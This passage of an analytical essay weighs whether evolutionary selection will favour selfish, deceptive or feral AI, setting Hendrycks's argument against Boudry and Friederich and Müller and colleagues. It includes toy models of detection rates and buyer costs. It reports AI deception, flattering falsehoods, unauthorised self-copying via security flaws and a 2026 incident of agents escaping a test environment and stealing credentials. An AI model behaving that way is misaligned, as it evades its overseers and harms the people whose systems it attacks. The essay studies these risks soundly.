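| Building a new model | Designs, data and training methods from earlier models | Engineers' changes, and chance differences in training | Developers, using tests |
| Selling it | The finished weights | The ability, price and behaviour of rival models | Customers |
| Adapting it | Weights, instructions, memories and tools | Further training and rewritten instructions | Users, and businesses that build on the model |

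Success at one stage need not carry over to another. A developer might abandon the design of a model that millions of people use, while a model that nobody bought might pass on a training method to later rivals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies borrow so much from each other that lines of descent become tangled, which weakens the comparison with animals that inherit only from their parents.

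A "more powerful" AI system could be more capable, meaning it can do harder tasks, or more power-seeking, meaning it tends to gain resources and resist control. Customers plainly select for capability, but someone who wants a program that books flights reliably has no obvious reason to want one that resists being switched off. The claim that selection favours power-seeking therefore needs a separate argument.

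### Hendrycks's two premises

The best-known argument on this question comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will reuse earlier work, and some agents will be copied more than others. He also argues that companies and armies that let AI make decisions unchecked will outcompete those that check everything, so human control will weaken. If AI systems then design their own successors, he expects that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

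His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require selfish intentions. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more descendants whether or not it understands why.

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agents not to break the law and another telling its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic agents, less altruistic rivals will outcompete them.

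Whether the lawbreaking agent does better depends on the penalty. Suppose that breaking a law earns a company $1 million and the authorities catch it one time in 20. The company gains $500,000 on average if the fine is $10 million, but loses $500,000 if it is $30 million. With the larger fine, an agent that weighed the odds correctly would obey the law too, and the looser instruction would bring no advantage.

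The definition of selfishness is also very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a person jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts systems that help people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. By this standard selfish AI already exists, but a tractor that replaces farm workers is selfish too. The conclusion is alarming because such systems might deceive people or resist control, but it would take further evidence to show that they will.

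Large models take weeks or months to train, so very short generations of AI systems would have to come from smaller changes, such as new instructions or tools. These changes can already happen quickly. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

### Dogs, aircraft and reactors

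Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

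A population can be called domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated by this definition, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. But domesticated systems can be dangerous. People breed some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

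Competition between companies might still produce dangerous systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers and face lawsuits, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

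These examples show that competition doesn't always reward dangerous products, but the outcome depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. Airline customers have reason to demand safety because they are on the plane, but someone who buys an AI system to write misleading advertisements isn't the person being misled, and may have little reason to prefer an honest system. Nuclear accidents also harm people who never chose the supplier, and regulation did much to make reactors safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses and because engineers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous.

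A clever system might also hide selfish aims during testing. Boudry and Friederich object that it would have to be selfish already, so concealment can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to an evolutionary explanation, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a flaw in training could make a system selfish and concealment could then protect that selfishness. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out disasters of this kind.

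### The model that Cowen asked for

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without an explicit model, though biology and economics both have many. Cowen wanted such a model to include the fact that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts like those that reward employees for good work. If AI systems did no useful work under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, which would also be selection.

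A very small model shows why the first of these matters. Suppose that deceptive AI systems exaggerate their results and so attract 5% more users than honest ones in each round of replacement. People also detect and withdraw a fraction q of the deceptive systems in each round. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then changes each round by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − q)

Deceptive systems spread if people catch fewer than about 4.8% of them per round, and decline if people catch more. If people catch 10%, the ratio of deceptive systems to others halves about every 12 rounds. If they catch 2%, deceptive systems grow from 1% of the total to half in about 160 rounds. These numbers are invented, but evidence could resolve the disagreement when it is framed this way. Hendrycks's argument requires the advantage of deception to exceed the rate at which people remove deceptive systems, while Boudry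 and Friederich's requires the opposite.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people are winning this contest so far. When a model behaves deceptively, its developer retrains it, and models have been scoring better on tests of whether they behave as intended. This retraining does select against deception. The scores are weaker evidence, because they would also rise if models had become better at recognising tests.

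### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and control erodes. In an ecosystem, whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not anyone wants it. They argue that this reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world like Avida in which programs compete for memory and processing time. Both parasites and parasites of those parasites evolved there.

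This is nearly the same distinction as the one between domesticated and feral AI. Everyone in the exchange agrees that an ecosystem of self-copying AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how well breeding protects us and how close we are to losing control of it.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers could breed cows for more milk without making them harder to control, because giving more milk doesn't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system evade control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it would be easy to control however well it played, which makes it a poor guide to agents that can run code and use the internet. Ability doesn't supply a motive to escape, as Boudry says,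 but it could make deception harder to detect, which would lower q in the small model.

They also disagree about whether current research still counts as breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether the change is an improvement. Müller and colleagues think that such methods are edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that this is still breeding because success depends mainly on two sets of programming problems chosen by people, and he is right by the definition both sides use.

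Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, are a harder case. Müller and colleagues say that a company may select for docility while later users select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their different tastes make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction, just as dogs did not all become alike. This answer works for traits on which tastes differ, but not if nearly all users reward the same trait, such as telling them they are right.

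### The exchange in July

Boudry condensed his argument into a letter to PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) replied in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong. People can judge a complex system only by what it does, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a million uses would produce about ten such failures.

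They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instruction, and in which models had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies on other machines. They conceded that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they could allow the move from breeding to an ecosystem. Because the worst outcome might be the collapse of human society, they called for regulation before the danger is certain.

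Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that excessive caution does harm too, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of dirtier fuels. He also denied that current models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's false markings spread because they help the moth survive, but deceiving a user has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

This last claim is too strong. As Hendrycks notes, merely appearing useful can make people more likely to adopt a system. If a chatbot's flattering falsehoods bring users back, its developer may well train the next model on what those users liked. This feedback does exist, though it is slower and less direct than in moths, and people can interrupt it at any point.

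Readers of Boudry's essay raised a July 2026 incident in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader argued that the agents were in effect preserving and copying themselves when they stole credentials and set up many short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. The incident is strong evidence against relying on containment. To evolve, escaped agents would also have to keep themselves running, make altered copies and pass on the changes that helped.

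Rana and Singh want regulators to check for these conditions directly, by asking whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to it persist, how it can vary, what selects among the variants, and what it can reach, such as cloud computers or robots. The checks assess whether a system can "become a lineage", which is different from how capable it is. A highly capable model that loses every change when it is switched off would pass these checks more easily than a less capable agent that can rent computers and edit its own copies.

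Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Such control would affect the many people who now copy and modify open-weight models, not only those who try to release self-replicating agents.

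### Could people and AI evolve as one?

So far, this section has treated AI systems as either livestock or rivals. Rainey and Hochberg suggest another possibility in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). As people and AI come to depend on each other, they might form a single evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the combination.

This has happened before, when bacteria became mitochondria. A dividing cell passes mitochondria to both daughter cells, so successful combinations of cell and mitochondria can reproduce.

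A person and a chatbot do not reproduce together in this way. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbot, and its developer can replace the model for millions of users overnight. The number of copies also doesn't depend on how many children its users have. A closer match might be a business that passes its own AI systems on to each new branch, if the branches differ and the successful ones start new branches.

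*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new unit of selection. AI is clearly changing how people store and pass on information, but it has not yet created a new unit of selection. If it did, the partnership would not necessarily benefit both sides. An AI that could spread only through its human partners would do badly if it ruined them. But people might still lose their independence, as mitochondria lost most of their genes after they joined the cell.

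### What buyers pay for

While people still choose which AI systems to use, whether a smarter system beats its competitors depends on prices. The buyer pays for each attempt at a task and bears the cost of any failure. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per attempt and fails 10% of the time, while a large one costs 50 cents and fails 1% of the time.

| Cost of a failure | Average total with the small model | Average total with the large model |
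|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.11 | $0.51 |
| $10 | $1.01 | $0.60 |
| $100 | $10.01 | $1.50 |

The large model is worth its price only when a failure costs more than about $5.44. Sensible buyers would use the small one to sort photographs and the large one to check a contract, so both would survive, as in the case of two species with different foods.

Long tasks favour capability more strongly than short ones because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task without error about 82% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 98% and 82%. If people increasingly ask agents to complete long tasks unaided, a small gain in reliability could justify a much higher price.

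Cheaper computing can increase demand for the most capable models, because the difference in price matters less. If both prices in the example fell to a tenth, the large model would become worthwhile for any failure costing more than about 54 cents. Better small models can reduce that demand. If the small model's failure rate fell from 10% to 2% at the original prices, the large one would be worth buying only when a failure cost more than $49.

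Counts of how often people use small and large models can mislead for the same reason. A business that gives 99 tasks to the small model and two to the large one uses the small one for 98% of its tasks, but spends slightly more on the large one. Revenue probably matters more than number of uses for what developers build next, since it funds the next model.

AI buyers also don't have to maintain a large brain while it sits idle, because they can use a large model for one difficult question and a small one for the rest. Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes systems that start up dozens of specialised models when needed and then shut them down. The developer still has to pay for training, however many people use the model. A training bill of $100 million adds 1 cent to the cost of each task if the model performs 10 billion tasks, but $10 if it performs 10 million. Developers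 of very capable models therefore need a large market, or buyers with problems that are worth a lot to solve.

### Many simple copies against a few clever ones

An AI system that had escaped human control would not need to please buyers. It would need computers it could use without permission, and a small program can run on far more machines than a large model can. Someone who thinks ants are more likely to succeed than humans could reasonably expect simple, fast-copying agents to take over. In 20 hours, a program that doubles every hour goes from one copy to about a million, while one that doubles once a day still has only one.

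The HUN-REN Centre's biological example is the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals despite having no brain. On this view, AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, and selection outside human control might not make it more intelligent, because a bigger model would be harder to copy.

Computer viruses are the nearest thing to a real test. A comment on one of Boudry's posts notes that they have been spreading since the 1980s, now among billions of machines, without taking over the internet. When defenders repair a flaw, viruses that depend on it stop spreading. Copying quickly is a great advantage until then, but a virus that could find new flaws itself might last longer. Ordinary viruses rely on human programmers to find them, so their failure to take over is weak evidence about agents that can find flaws themselves.

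Defence can also make the survivors harder to remove. If defenders destroy 99.9% of a million copies, 1,000 remain. The next attempt should work equally well if those copies survived by luck, but probably won't if a heritable difference protected them. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in this way. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, observes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

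Boudry nevertheless expects a lasting arms race, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He recognises that humans are an exception, having driven several large mammals to extinction, but argues that well-behaved AI would be a stronger opponent for feral AI than those mammals were for humans. This is a good reason for hope if the defenders have more computers and equally capable models, but a weaker one if the most capable system escapes.

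### Drift, slack and foresight

Some processes that weaken selection in animals have plausible counterparts in AI development. If only five companies built leading models and copied each other's habits at random, a habit with no merit that started at one company would have a one in five chance of eventually becoming universal, the same as a neutral mutation in a population of five. Tests are also noisy. When a model solves half of 500 problems, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 percentage points, so developers can easily keep a change that did nothing or discard one that improved the model by one point. However, companies do not copy at random, and they can run a larger test if a small difference matters to them.

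Investors who fund research before it earns anything give a company slack from surplus resources. A company whose customers stay even when its product falls behind has slack from relaxed competition. Well-funded companies may still compete fiercely, so one kind of slack can exist without the other. Either kind could let a company pursue an unpromising idea, or spend months on safety tests that a struggling company would skip. Hendrycks similarly says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

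But engineers need slack for a different reason than animals do. In the earlier example, a mixed population of a million animals needed about a billion generations to evolve an eye with three parts that were useless separately. Someone who understands lenses can design all three parts and build them together. A company can also sell nothing for years while it develops a design that will work only when finished. It has to persuade investors to wait, but each stage doesn't have to outcompete the last. Boudry and Friederich count these planned leaps among the main differences between technology and natural evolution.

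Designers' foresight is limited by their understanding. Engineers still use trial and error when a problem has too many possible solutions to analyse, and evolutionary methods often find better answers than deliberate design. AI systems may also learn to plan for themselves. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could work out what it needs to copy itself and survive, then find the code to do it.

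Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems that can direct their own improvement would have no reason to submit to blind evolution, so natural selection would matter less as intelligence grew. This may be true within a single system, but it doesn't follow for several competing systems. Companies plan carefully, and markets still eliminate many of them. If ten self-improving systems competed for the same computers, each might choose its own changes very carefully, and those that gained the most computers would still become the most common.
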